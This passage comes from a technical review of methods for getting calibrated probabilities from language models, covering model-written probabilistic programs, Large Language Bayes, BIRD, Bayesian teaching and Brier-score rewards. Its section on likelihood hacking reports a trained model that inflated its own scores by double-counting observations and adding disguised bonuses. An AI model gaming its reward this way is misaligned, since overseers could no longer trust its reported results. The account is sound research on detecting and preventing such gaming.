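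Next it turns that version into code, defining all the functions that the facts and questions need. In the program for Kay's story, a player has a 5% chance of pulling a muscle in any match, and an injury reduces the player's pull to 70%. The system accepts a program if it runs and returns answers. Finally, rejection sampling keeps the simulated tournaments that match the reported facts, and the answers from those tournaments form a distribution for each question.

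### Comparing the programs with people

Wong and colleagues compared the system with people in three experiments. Each used short stories about tournament results, such as one in which Peyton loses three matches with three different partners. Eight questions followed each story, three about athletes' lasting strength, three about their effort or accuracy in a particular match, and two about future matches. Participants gave five guesses per question to show how uncertain they were.

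| Experiment | What the story explained | Stories | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The variables and how they affect results | 18 | 78 |
| 2 | Only which variables matter | 18 | 80 |
| 3 | As in experiment 2, plus a new detail such as an injury or an energy drink | 9 | 20 |

The sports were tug-of-war, canoe racing and biathlon. Experiment 3 left out biathlon and used new details written by another 20 people.

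For each story, the system wrote one program for each of ten simulated participants. Wong and colleagues compared it with the same language model answering directly and with that model reasoning in words before answering. In experiments 1 and 2, they also compared it with a handwritten program for each sport. They measured how well each method's average answers correlated with people's. They also compared the full spread of answers using the Wasserstein distance, which is how far one set of answers would have to move along the scale, on average, to match the other.

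On both measures, the programs generally agreed with people about as well as one half of the participants agreed with the other half. People's answers varied a lot, so this standard is less demanding than it sounds. The programs' advantage over the language-model baselines was larger in canoe racing than in tug-of-war, which psychologists have used in published experiments that the language model may have seen in training. In biathlon, the programs and baselines did about equally well. The programs' advantage was largest in experiment 3, where the stories contained new details.

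That last result is encouraging, but the researchers had made the task easier in two ways. Wong and colleagues chose the nine details from 81, keeping single sentences about one athlete and one event or trait. The programs also handled "from then on" badly until the researchers added functions for the order of events to the examples in the prompt. Stronger baselines might also narrow the gap, although Wong and colleagues expect newer reasoning models to write better programs as well as answer such questions better.

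None of this measures calibration, because the athletes are fictional and Peyton has no true strength to check an answer against. Suppose that people and programs both gave the favourite an 80% chance in each of 100 real canoe races, and the favourites won 60. The programs would match people perfectly but still be badly overconfident. A theory of human reasoning should reproduce people's mistakes, but a system that gives advice should not. Wong and colleagues leave testing accuracy against the facts to future work.

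In *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), Zhang, Jagadish and colleagues extended the method to nearly 15,000 invented scenarios about sport, healthcare and general topics. On the stories from the 2025 experiments, their programs' answers agreed closely with those of the earlier programs. They then treated their programs' answers as correct and measured how far language models' direct answers were from them. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse than Llama-3-8B, a much smaller and older model. The comparison cannot show whether Gemini is poor at reasoning under uncertainty or made different but equally reasonable assumptions about how much effort athletes make.

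### What code adds

As with other decomposed answers, people can dispute the individual numbers in a program. Someone who thinks a pulled muscle halves an athlete's strength can change 0.7 to 0.5 and run the program again.

All the answers also come from the same simulated tournaments, so they are coherent apart from sampling noise, which helps when a result is surprising. In one canoe-racing story, an athlete's teams repeatedly lost to another athlete's teams, with one exception. The language models inferred from the exception that this athlete was particularly strong, while people and programs still rated the athlete below average. The small tournament above shows why one surprising result doesn't change a program's estimate too much. If Gabe beats Josh three times, the probability that Gabe has a strength of 60 rises to 0.83. If he then loses once, it falls only to 0.71, because the three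 wins still count as evidence and he may have lost because he was lazy that day.

One function covers every case, like the rule for wet grass in the Scientist AI example, and users can add a result or ask another question without a new program. Applying knowledge to a new kind of situation is harder. Lange and Kording note that people who understand cups readily apply that knowledge to bowls, and that such analogies are awkward to express in standard causal models. The 2025 system could rearrange pieces of its example programs to fit a new sport, but it struggled to invent a piece that none of the examples contained.

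### Missing causes and invented numbers

A program can account only for the causes written into it. Suppose the language model had left laziness out of the program for the small tournament, so that the stronger player always won. After Gabe's victory, the program would put his chance of winning the rematch at 0.75 instead of 0.60. The omission makes the answer more confident because strength becomes the only explanation for his first win. The answer is still coherent, and the program gives no warning that a cause is missing.

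The numbers in a program are often guesses as well. If the chance of a lazy match were 0.05 instead of 0.25, Gabe's chance in the rematch would be 0.70. In the 2025 experiments, the language model had to make up many such figures. One program multiplied an athlete's pull by 1.3 after an energy drink. For a canoe race, the background text described effort as "somewhat contingent" on strength, but the code gave weak athletes an 80% chance of low effort and strong ones a 5% chance. A single low-effort race is then 16-to-1 evidence that an athlete is weak rather than strong, which is a stronger link than most readers would take "somewhat" to mean.

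A more carefully written program would treat such a number as unknown and give it a range of values, which makes the answers less certain. If the code contains only the figure 0.7, the final probability does not reflect the uncertainty about that figure.

### Code that runs but models the wrong thing

Some errors show up only when someone compares the program with data. Suppose a helpdesk gets an average of four calls an hour, but some hours are quiet and others very busy. The Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts, assumes that calls arrive independently at a constant rate, so the variance of the hourly counts equals their mean. Under this model, the probability of twelve or more calls in an hour is about 0.09%. If the variance is 12, the probability under a common alternative, the negative binomial distribution, is about 3.9%. The two programs differ by very little code and both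 run without errors, but a helpdesk that plans its staffing with the Poisson model will get twelve or more calls in an hour about 40 times as often as it expects.

In *Calibration, Not Compilation*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured how often language models make this kind of mistake. They asked nine models to write 45 programs each, from neutral descriptions of nine types of statistical problem. They had generated the data, so they could compare each program's predictions for new data with those of a correct program. Between 74% and 100% of each model's programs ran. Of those, the share with a statistical error ranged from 15% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 47% for GPT-4o mini, with Gemini 3.1 Pro at 24% and GPT-5.1 at 34%. Ordinary software tests, which checked that a program ran and returned numbers in the right format, caught none of these errors. The 2025 system's final check was a test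 of this kind.

Better checks compare the program with data. One is to simulate data from the fitted program and see whether they resemble the real data. The Poisson helpdesk program, for example, would almost never simulate an hour with twelve calls, while the real records would have many such hours. Another is to score the program's predictions on unseen data. Xu and colleagues tested such checks on 200 cases with a planted error. With a correct program for comparison, the checks found 88% of the errors and raised false alarms on 2% of the correct programs. Without one, as is usual in practice, they found 62% to 78% of the errors. Simulation-based calibration, which tests a program on data simulated from its own assumptions, found only 5% by itself, no more than its rate of false alarms.

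Reports from these checks also helped language models correct their programs. Of 98 faulty programs that the more capable models had written, they repaired 84% after reading a description of how the program failed to fit the data, 71% after a review by another language model, and 46% when told only that something might be wrong. They repaired 36% when told that all the software tests had passed. *RefineStat* (2025) applies the same idea to language models with up to 8 billion parameters, which rewrite a program's prior or likelihood when it fails the diagnostic checks.

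A program that fits all the available data can still get the direction of causation wrong. For example, suppose that in a group of 100 people, half drink coffee in the evening. Of the coffee drinkers, 40 sleep badly and 10 sleep well, and of the others, 10 sleep badly and 40 sleep well. In one program coffee causes bad sleep, and in another bad sleep leads people to drink coffee. Both give a coffee drinker an 80% chance of sleeping badly, and checking their predictions can't distinguish them. But if everyone gives up coffee, the share of bad sleepers falls to 20% under the first program and stays at 50% under the second. Xu and colleagues list this ambiguity as a limit of their method. Lange and Kording explain that determining the direction requires either background knowledge or data from interventions. A language model that writes causal programs from general knowledge is supplying background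 knowledge, which may be incorrect.

### Programs that inflate their own scores

If programs calculate their own scores, a language model trained to write programs that fit better can learn to write ones that inflate the score instead. In *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis*, Karwowski, Kaddar and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model with 4 billion parameters for programs that gave a high probability to three yes-or-no observations. The probabilities of the eight possible results should add up to 1, but by the fifth training step some programs broke this rule. Later programs counted an observation twice or added a bonus to the score under a name such as "regularisation". The highest-scoring programs reported "probabilities" above 1,000.

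Such programs remained rare, with the bonus construct in about 4% of valid programs, but more training on the same reward would favour them. Karwowski and colleagues designed a restricted language that requires a program to use each observation exactly once and forbids bonuses. They proved that programs in this language always give probabilities that add up to 1. However, only 62% of 1,163 existing statistical models fitted a practical version of the language with little or no change. A program whose probabilities add up to 1 can also still have missing causes or bad guesses.

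### The cost of running the program

Rejection sampling discards most of its samples when the facts are unlikely. If a muscle injury has a 5% chance, at least 19 of every 20 simulated tournaments can't be used for Kay's story, even before the match results rule out more. If ten match results each had a 50% chance, about one run in a thousand would match them all. In experiment 3, Wong and colleagues cut the number of samples from 1,000 to 500 because the added details made sampling so slow.

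Faster algorithms exist, but they can fail. Xu and colleagues left some types of model out of their main results because their algorithm could not explore the possibilities properly even when the program was correct. An inaccurate probability may therefore come from the program or from the software that runs it.

Newer systems also write world models as code for practical tasks. In *Predictive Code Worlds* (2026), a robot's language model writes an executable model of the scene and tests its plans in it before acting. This raised the robot's score from 49.4% to 78.2%. The score measures task performance, which can be good even when the robot's probabilities are poor, if its preferred action is usually right. Of these 2026 studies, the study by Xu and colleagues gives the most direct evidence about the quality of the probabilities in model-written programs, but it covers only small, standard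 statistical problems.

All these probabilities depend on the program being right. In the small tournament, 0.60 is the correct answer if the rules are correct, but it does not account for the chance that they are wrong. A Bayesian would also average over other programs. The 2025 system wrote ten programs per story, but they tended to resemble one another and the examples in the prompt, and the system did not weight them by the evidence. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026) approximates the posterior over programs with a weighted set sampled from a language model.

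## Averaging over several models proposed by a language model

A program that leaves out a cause, such as laziness in the tug-of-war tournament, can be overconfident without showing any sign of it. One remedy is to ask the language model for many programs and average their answers, giving more weight to the programs that predicted the data better. *Large Language Bayes* (Domke, 2025) did this with about a thousand programs for most problems. A system called BIRD handles decisions that come with a description but no data. It has the language model list the relevant factors and combines them by a formula.

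### How a program gets its weight

In Domke's system, the user describes the problem in ordinary language, lists the data and says what to predict. A language model, Llama-3.3-70B, then writes many candidate programs. Domke uses the language model itself as the prior. If *t* is the description, the prior probability *p*(*m* | *t*) of a program *m* is the probability that the language model writes it. For data *x*, Bayes' rule gives

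$$p(m \mid x, t) = \frac{p(m \mid t)\,p(x \mid m)}{p(x \mid t)}$$

Here *p*(*x* | *m*) is the marginal likelihood, the probability that the program gives to the data, averaged over all possible values of its unknown parameters. The denominator is the same for every program.

Ideally, one would average the answers of all possible programs using these posterior probabilities. Nobody can list all the programs, though, and the language model's probability of writing each one is not available either. Sampling gets round both problems. The programs arrive in proportion to *p*(*m* | *t*), when they should arrive in proportion to *p*(*m* | *x*, *t*), so each one needs a correction equal to the ratio of the two:

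$$\frac{p(m \mid x, t)}{p(m \mid t)} = \frac{p(x \mid m)}{p(x \mid t)}$$

The unavailable probability has cancelled. Rescaling the corrections for *N* sampled programs so that they add up to 1 removes *p*(*x* | *t*) as well:

$$w_n = \frac{p(x \mid m_n)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} p(x \mid m_k)}$$

The prior still has an effect, because a program that the language model writes 300 times gets 300 shares of the weight.

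One of Domke's test problems is small enough to try this by hand. The data are weather records for 22 days. It rained on eight of them, in three separate spells, and the last three days were wet. The table compares three programs. Domke's language model wrote programs like those in the top and bottom rows, and the third program is the coin toss.

| Program | Probability of the data, per 10 million | Weight | Chance of rain tomorrow |
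|---|---|---|---|
| Rain depends on the day before, with unknown rates | 21.8 | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Every day is a fair coin toss | 2.4 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| Every day is independent, with an unknown rate | 1.4 | 0.05 | 0.38 |

The weighted average is 0.64, while a plain average of the three predictions is 0.51.

The coin toss beats the bottom program, whose rate is unknown, even though a rate of 8 in 22 fits these data better than a half. With its rate fixed at 8 in 22, the bottom program would give the data a probability of 5.5 per 10 million. But it treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely at the start, and most of those rates fit badly, so the average is only 1.4 per 10 million. The marginal likelihood thus penalizes flexibility even though no one adds an explicit penalty. The top program is more flexible still, with two unknown rates, but it wins because the wet days come in spells.

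For most programs, no formula gives the average over parameters. Domke therefore samples parameter values from each program's posterior, fits a bell-shaped distribution *q* to them, draws 25 new settings *z* from *q*, and computes

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{1}{25}\sum_{k=1}^{25} \frac{p(z_k, x \mid m)}{q(z_k)}\right] \le \log p(x \mid m)$$

The ratio inside the sum equals the marginal likelihood on average, but the logarithm of an average of only 25 draws tends to be too low. Domke repeats the draw 10,000 times to estimate *L* and uses *e^L* as the weight. The error cancels only if every program's estimate is too low by the same factor. Stan, the programming language Domke used, leaves out a factor of two when a program restricts a bell curve centred on zero to positive values, so such a program gets half the weight it should.

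### Results on the test problems

Domke compared the weighted average with a plain one, in which every working program counts equally. On the rain problem, many programs resembled the top or bottom row of the table above, but a single program with a higher marginal likelihood than any of these took essentially all the weight in the weighted average. In that program, the chance of rain drifts from day to day with very large random jumps, an assumption few statisticians would have chosen. The data don't include the next day's weather, and a single day could hardly settle which forecast was better.

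The coin problems show the effect of the user's description. In all three versions, a coin has landed heads 14 times in 20. When the user says the coin came straight from the US mint, several hundred of the programs assume a bias within a few hundredths of 0.5, and each gets a weight of about 0.003. Two programs with looser assumptions predict the data better and get about 0.036 each, but the others outnumber them so heavily that the final answer stays close to 0.5. When the user says only that the coin looks standard, programs that allow a wide range of biases get most of the weight. This seems sensible, but it depends entirely on the language model writing programs with narrow and wide ranges in reasonable proportions.

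In the polling problem, three pollsters with different error rates tracked a politician's approval over a year. A very simple program received nearly all the weight in the average. The language model also proposed more sophisticated programs, but many failed to compile and others had lower marginal likelihoods.

The temperature problem gives the most direct evidence about calibration. After seeing ten pairs of consecutive days from each of five cities, the system predicted the next day's temperature for 50 new days. Both averages produced 90% intervals that contained the true temperature 44 times, or 88%, and the weighted average's intervals were slightly narrower. However, 50 predictions are too few to distinguish a well-calibrated method from one that is off by several percentage points.

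Weighting helped most when the system had to estimate how the density of gold varied along a metal rod. Domke made up the density, so the right answer was known. With 30 measurements, the weighted average was slightly better than the plain one, and with 150 it was much better and close to the truth. The problem was hard for the language model, and of its 16,384 programs, only 192 worked on the small data set and 71 on the large one.

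Inference takes far more computing time than writing the programs. One graphics processor took about 14 minutes to produce 1,000 programs for the temperature problem. Inference took tens of hours of processor time per program, according to *Large Language Bayes*, so 1,000 programs take tens of thousands of hours. The programs can run in parallel, but Domke considers the method practical only for relatively small problems.

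### Why one program often takes nearly all the weight

Differences in marginal likelihood compound as data accumulate. If one program assigns each new observation a probability 10% higher than its competitor does, then after 100 observations it has 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 14,000, times the weight. This is appropriate if that program is true, but the weight also concentrates on one program when all of them are wrong, as it did with the two false theories about a fair coin.

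Bhide, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested Domke's weights on real data in *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings*, a follow-up that Domke co-wrote. They asked a language model for programs to predict the yearly losses of US counties from hurricanes, inland floods and wildfires, using 20 counties to set the weights and 10 to test the predictions. For each hazard, Domke's method gave almost all the weight to one program (1.000 for hurricanes, 1.000 for floods and 0.998 for wildfires).

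Their alternative, stacking, chooses the weights for the whole mixture together. It predicts each county from the other 19 and looks for the weights that maximize

$$\sum_{i} \log \sum_{k} w_k\, p(x_i \mid x_{-i}, m_k)$$

where *x*₋ᵢ is the data without county *i*. They add a penalty for moving too far from Domke's weights. A program can now earn weight by doing well on the counties where the others do badly, even if its overall score is lower. Stacking divided the weight 76–24 for hurricanes, 59–41 for floods and 67–33 for wildfires, with a trace on a third program for hurricanes.

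The predictions barely changed. On the log score for the test counties, where higher is better, stacking got −5.999 against −5.983 for hurricanes and −177.897 against −177.922 for wildfires. For floods, both scores were −370.340. If half the weight can move to another program without changing the score, the two programs are probably near copies, so the more even weights don't show more real uncertainty. The flood score is also very poor, at −37 or worse per county, so both mixtures gave some of the actual losses almost no probability. Bhide and colleagues acknowledge that the mixture depends on the quality and variety of the programs, and that they haven't shown that its weights reflect the true uncertainty.

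### Two ways of writing one model

Another problem is that Domke's estimated weights can depend on how a program is written, even when the model is the same. Suppose a program needs an effect for each of eight schools. It can draw each effect directly from a bell curve with an unknown mean and spread, or it can draw a number from a standard bell curve, multiply it by the unknown spread and add the unknown mean. Both versions define the same model, so their marginal likelihoods are equal. But the estimate *L* depends on how well a bell curve fits the program's posterior, which differs between the two versions.

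Xu (2026), in *Large Language Bayes Is Not Reparameterisation-Invariant*, found that Domke's procedure gave the indirect version 1.9 times the weight of the direct one on the eight schools problem, and 8.9 times on a made-up problem with 64 groups. Using a hundred times as many draws per estimate reduced these factors only to 1.3 and 3.2. A cruder approximation gave the direct version more weight for some other kinds of data, so always preferring one style would not fix the problem.

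Language models differ widely in which version they write. Xu collected 360 programs from six models. Among the programs that could be classified, GPT-4o mini always wrote the direct version, Claude Opus 5 never did, and GPT-5.5 did about half the time. So the weight of a hypothesis can depend on which language model wrote it. Xu's repair generates the other version automatically, checks that it is equivalent, and uses the higher of the two estimates. It works only for kinds of rewriting that somebody has supplied in advance.

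An error of a factor of two or nine won't change the order of two programs when one is ahead by a million to one, but it can when they are close. The error mostly doesn't affect simple programs, so it tends to put more elaborate ones at a disadvantage. It may have helped the simple program come out ahead in the polling problem, though Xu did not test that. Xu also did not rerun Domke's full system, and no independent group appears to have published a replication of the original test problems.

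### BIRD: listing factors instead of writing programs

Domke's method needs numerical data to set the weights, but many everyday decisions come with only a sentence or two of description. Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2024) designed *BIRD* for these decisions. In their main example, a government is deciding whether to build a charging station for electric cars on a busy highway with no other stations nearby.

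The language model first sees only the general decision, without the details of the site, which is meant to keep those details from biasing its list of factors. It writes ten sentences describing situations that would favour each outcome and summarizes them as factors, each with a few possible values. The factors might be nearby chargers, the type of road, and shops where drivers can wait.

The system then picks 128 random combinations in which every factor has a value. The language model rates each combination on a seven-step scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", which the system converts to numbers from 0% to 100%. Next, it fits one probability *p* to each factor value so that the following formula reproduces the ratings as closely as possible:

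$$P(\text{build} \mid f_1, \dots, f_N) = \frac{\prod_j p_j}{\prod_j p_j + \prod_j (1-p_j)}$$

Finally, the language model infers factor values from the description of the site. If the description gives no information about a factor, the system treats all of that factor's values as equally likely and averages over them.

Suppose the fitted probabilities are 0.7 for no nearby chargers, 0.8 for a major road, 0.75 for shops and 0.25 for no shops. From the description we know there are no nearby chargers and there is a major road, but not whether there are shops. The formula gives 0.97 with shops and 0.76 without them, and BIRD averages the two to get 0.86. The calculation also shows that the next question to ask is whether there are shops. In a test of such follow-up questions, people preferred BIRD's question in 53% of cases and the language model's own in 33%.

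The formula assumes that the factors are independent. If the list contained both "major road" and "heavy traffic", each with a probability of 0.8, the formula would combine them to give 0.94, although they are largely the same evidence.

### How BIRD compares with directly stated probabilities

Feng and colleagues adapted three data sets. Common2Sense has 3,822 cases about common-sense comparisons, Plasma has 1,395 about everyday plans, and Today has 1,000 about the order of events. GPT-4 wrote the extra conditions in the first two. In a sample of 100 from each of those two, three human reviewers all agreed on the label for 91%.

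The researchers tested the probabilities on 350 pairs of conditions from Common2Sense in which both supported the same outcome. Crowd workers judged which condition supported it more strongly, or whether the two were equal. Each method gave a probability for each condition without access to the other, and the researchers checked whether the order of the two probabilities matched the workers' judgement. BIRD was right on about 59% of the pairs with either Llama 2 or Llama 3.1. The same models were right on about 30% when they stated probabilities directly, and GPT-4 was right on 29% after reasoning in words.

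Those baselines are worse than they look, because always choosing the first condition would have scored 44%. One likely reason is that language models often give different cases the same round number, while the workers called only 12% of the pairs equal. GPT-4 reached 54% when it saw both conditions together and only had to choose between them, so BIRD's advantage seems to come largely from producing finer distinctions. Fitting the probabilities adds little on this test, since with Llama 3.1 the system scored 57% when it instead used 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 for factor values that favoured an outcome, were neutral or counted against it.

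This tests ordering, not calibration. A system that answered 0.51 and 0.52 would get the same score as one that answered 0.90 and 0.95. Feng and colleagues had first asked seven annotators for absolute probabilities, but the annotators could not agree.

On choosing the likelier outcome, BIRD did about as well as letting the language model reason in words. The figures are percent correct:

| Data set | BIRD, Llama 3.1 | Reasoning in words, Llama 3.1 | BIRD, Llama 2 | Reasoning in words, Llama 2 |
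|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 74.3 | 72.6 | 73.9 | 71.5 |
| Plasma | 73.0 | 71.5 | 74.0 | 76.8 |
| Common2Sense | 92.3 | 90.8 | 89.0 | 93.8 |

These scores exclude cases where the description matched none of BIRD's factors. With Llama 3.1, that was 34% of the cases in Today, 19% in Plasma and 27% in Common2Sense, and with Llama 2 it was more than half of those in Today. Returning "unknown" is better than guessing, but users would need another method for those questions.

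### What each system treats as uncertain

Domke's system accounts for uncertainty about which program is right and about the unknown quantities inside each one, and it can update both from data. BIRD uses a single list of factors and a single formula for each decision. It accounts for uncertainty only about factors that the description doesn't mention, and it has no data to show how common their values are. For a question about whether one person or six can carry a cup more easily, one factor Llama 2 listed was whether the six people walk in a special formation to spread the weight. If the description doesn't mention this, BIRD gives it a probability of one half.

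BIRD also doesn't average over different lists of factors. Its derivation assumes that the list is complete. Feng and colleagues examined cases that BIRD with Llama 2 got wrong and reasoning in words got right, and in 57% of them the factors did not cover everything relevant in the description. In 30% the language model matched the description to the wrong values, and in 13% the final calculation was inaccurate. BIRD asks for example situations before asking for factors, which raised accuracy by about four percentage points over asking for a list straight away.

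### When every proposal has the same gap

Averaging over many programs protects against an omission only if some of the programs don't share it. A weighted average always falls within the range of the individual predictions. In the small tug-of-war tournament, ten programs without laziness might use ten different pairs of strengths, such as 40 and 60 or 30 and 70. All ten would give Gabe a 0.75 chance in the rematch, and so would any average of them. Their agreement would make 0.75 look reliable, even though the correct answer is 0.60.

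Even one good program may not help much. Suppose one of the ten does include laziness. Before the first match, all ten programs gave Gabe a 0.5 chance of winning it, so his win doesn't favour any of them. Each gets a weight of 0.1, and the average falls only to 0.735. It would take more matches for the better program to get a larger weight than the others.

Asking for more programs helps if omissions are partly due to chance. If each program has a 90% chance of omitting a certain cause, independently of the others, then there is about a 12% chance that all of 20 programs will omit it, and almost no chance that all of 100 will. If the language model includes the cause in only one program in a thousand, there is still a 37% chance that all of 1,000 programs will omit it. Similarly, in Domke's analysis, the number of samples needed grows with the mismatch between the programs that the language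 model tends to write and those that the data favour. The prompt therefore includes an instruction to be creative, but the model still produced large clusters of nearly identical programs.

The weights always add up to 1, however badly all the programs fit, so they don't show whether the programs share a gap. Checking the mixture against the data can detect such a gap, as it can for a single program, and the language model can then revise its proposals.

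Some newer systems revise their models during the search. Wahl, Schenk and colleagues (2026), in *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM-Based Model Discovery*, keep a population of candidate models. A language model repeatedly refines the candidates, and the system weights them by how well they explain the data. They report that this improved the match between simulated and real data on several scientific systems. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) weights a pool of programs by marginal likelihood, as Domke does, and also helps to choose experiments. Xu notes that any system which ranks programs by estimates of this kind can inherit the problem with equivalent versions. Revision also depends on the data showing that something is wrong. After one tug-of-war match, a program without laziness fits the record well, so nothing prompts the language model to add it.

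## Training a language model to give Bayesian or scored probabilities directly

Averaging over a thousand programs can take tens of thousands of hours of processor time for one problem. To reduce this computation, researchers have tried doing the explicit calculation only during training, so that the language model later answers without it. They have trained models either to imitate a program that applies Bayes' rule exactly or to output a confidence with each answer, using a scoring rule to determine the reward.

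### Imitating an exact Bayesian assistant

*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) uses a flight-booking task small enough for exact calculation. In each of five rounds, a simulated traveller chooses one of three flights, and an assistant tries to guess the choice before seeing it. Each flight has a departure time, a duration, a number of stops and a price, all on a scale from 0 to 1. The traveller's preference for each feature is −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, where −1 means a strong preference for low values. The traveller multiplies each preference by the flight's value for that feature, adds up the results, and picks the flight with the highest total. There are 5⁴ − 1 = 624 possible travellers, leaving out the one who is indifferent to everything.

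The exact program, called the Bayesian Assistant, starts by giving all 624 travellers the same probability. After each choice, it rules out every traveller who would have chosen differently and rescales the probabilities of the rest. It then averages the remaining travellers' preferences and recommends the flight with the highest total under that average.

Suppose that only two travellers remain, one who cares only about price and one who cares equally about price and duration. The next three flights are:

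| Flight | Price | Duration | Total, price only | Total, price and duration | Total, average preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.9 | −0.10 | −1.00 | −0.55 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.40 | −0.60 | −0.50 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.1 | −0.80 | −0.90 | −0.85 |

The assistant recommends B, although the posterior probability that the traveller will choose it is only 0.5.

Qiu and colleagues trained versions of Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 6,240 conversations between simulated travellers and the Bayesian Assistant. The models learned to reproduce its recommendations, including the wrong ones. For comparison, the researchers trained other copies on the flights that the travellers really chose. They then tested all the models on new flights and on two other tasks. The table shows how often Gemma 2 was right after five rounds, in percent:

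| Task | Before training | Trained on true choices | Trained on the assistant's recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 37 | 61 | 76 |
| Hotels | 37 | 53 | 66 |
| Web shopping | 54 | 61 | 73 |

The Bayesian Assistant itself scored 81% on flights, and guessing would score 33%. The other two models showed the same order on every task.

Training on the assistant's recommendations works better than training on the right answers, even though the assistant is often wrong. In the example above, the right answer is A for one traveller and B for the other, and nothing in the conversation so far explains the difference. The assistant recommends B for both, so its choices are easier to learn from. Qiu and colleagues hypothesized that its best guesses would teach a model to remain uncertain. However, the training text contains only the recommendation, not the probability of 0.5, so higher accuracy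 on this task is not evidence of calibration.

The models in this experiment are also old. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones on estimating probabilities from tables of past cases and making decisions based on them. With at most one yes-or-no feature per case, GPT-5.5 at medium reasoning effort made no consequential mistakes. Models that did well on these simple tables made some when cases had more features, mainly because their probabilities were inaccurate. Qiu and colleagues leave open whether their training would help models that reason in words before answering.

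### Transfer to hotels, shops and people

The hotel task has the same structure as the flight task, with different features. Web shopping is a harder test because it uses descriptions of real products, and shoppers' preferences vary too much for anyone to write an exact Bayesian assistant. Training on the Bayesian assistant's flight recommendations still helped with web shopping, but its advantage over training on true choices was 12 percentage points for Gemma, 7 for Llama and only 3 for Qwen.

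Qiu and colleagues also had 500 people choose flights for themselves. The original models did well with these users from the start but did not improve over the rounds. van Steenkiste and Linzen (2026), in *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, explain that the original models often assume everyone wants the cheapest option, which is a good guess for real people but a bad one for simulated travellers with random tastes.

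With human users, the models trained on the assistant's recommendations did better than the assistant, even though they copied it imperfectly. The assistant's exact Bayesian reasoning again started from a wrong assumption, this time that people's choices always match their preferences. The users sometimes chose flights that did not fit the preferences they had stated. If a traveller who prefers short flights carelessly picks a long one, the assistant may permanently rule out that traveller's true preferences.

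### Looking inside the trained network

A network could copy the assistant's recommendations without estimating anybody's preferences. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs*, examined whether Qiu and colleagues' models do this, concentrating on Gemma. In the fifth round, the version trained on the assistant's recommendations agreed with the assistant 84% of the time, the version trained on true choices agreed 69%, and the original model was near chance. When the version trained on recommendations disagreed with the assistant, it usually favored the assistant's second choice, giving it an average probability of 52%, compared with 17% for the third.

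Tsvilodub and colleagues tested whether the networks' internal activity contained estimates of the traveller's preferences. They fitted linear probes, which are simple formulas, to predict from that activity the probabilities that the Bayesian Assistant gave to each preference after four rounds. The mismatch, measured by KL divergence (lower is closer), was 0.25 for the Bayesian-trained model and 0.40 for the one trained on true choices. Treating all five values of a preference as equally likely would give between 0.62 and 0.77, depending on the feature. So both networks contained information about the traveller's preferences, and linear probes could extract more of it from the Bayesian-trained one.

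That doesn't show that the network uses this information. Tsvilodub and colleagues therefore edited the network's activity. For each feature, they averaged the activity over the 500 conversations in which the assistant's estimate leaned most strongly in one direction, such as towards low prices. They mixed this average into the activity during a new conversation and checked whether the recommendation changed when it should have and otherwise stayed the same. A network unaffected by the edit would score about 0.5. The Bayesian-trained model scored 0.77 and the other 0.52. Random edits of the same size barely changed any recommendations.

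This is fairly good but incomplete evidence that the Bayesian-trained network uses its estimates. The edit had to cover 33 positions in the text and eight layers, because changing a single position in one layer had no effect. The researchers also chose those layers and positions to suit the Bayesian-trained model, which may have disadvantaged the other model. And the network's flight probabilities were no closer to the assistant's in conversations where the probes recovered the preferences more accurately.

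Two further experiments separate the quality of the estimates from how well the models use them. Inserting the Bayesian-trained model's activity patterns into the other model raised its score on the editing test from 0.52 to 0.61. That is still far below 0.77, so better estimates explain only part of the difference. Tsvilodub and colleagues also fed the preferences recovered by the probes into the Bayesian Assistant's formula. Agreement with the assistant rose from 69% to 78% for the model trained on true choices, but only from 84% to 86% for the Bayesian-trained one. The model trained on true choices had information that its own answers didn't use, and the explicit calculation used some of it. Because that calculation took place outside the network, it doesn't show how the network gets from preferences to a recommendation. Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that even the Bayesian-trained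 model only partly meets their requirements for using estimates as a Bayesian would.

The network's probabilities for the flights are harder to interpret. The Bayesian-trained model gave its chosen flight an average probability of 0.74, compared with 0.46 for the assistant. The assistant's figure comes from a formula that converts the flights' totals into probabilities, and it is not the posterior probability of the traveller's choice. In the example above, the formula gives flight C a probability of 0.27, although neither remaining traveller would choose it. The gap between 0.74 and 0.46 therefore does not show that the model was overconfident. It is better to compare the model's average probability with its accuracy. Qiu and colleagues found that the Bayesian-trained Gemma was right 76% of the time, which is close to 0.74. The version trained on true choices was right 61% of the time with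 an average probability of 0.72, so it was probably overconfident. A match between average probability and accuracy is only weak evidence of calibration, because overconfidence on some flights can cancel underconfidence on others.

### Paying for honest confidence

Few questions have an exact Bayesian assistant, but many have answers that a computer can check. Developers usually train reasoning models on such questions by giving a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess then earns as much as a well-founded answer, and a confident mistake costs no more than a hesitant one. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, ask the model for a confidence *q* along with its answer. With *c* equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

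$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

This is the usual reward minus the Brier score. A correct answer with a confidence of 0.9 earns 0.99, a wrong answer with the same confidence earns −0.81, and a wrong answer with a confidence of 0.3 earns −0.09.

One might worry that a model could do well by giving answers that are sure to be wrong and stating a confidence of zero. To see why this doesn't pay, suppose an answer has a probability *p* of being correct. Using the earlier formula for the expected Brier score, the expected reward is

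$$p - p(1-p) - (q-p)^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

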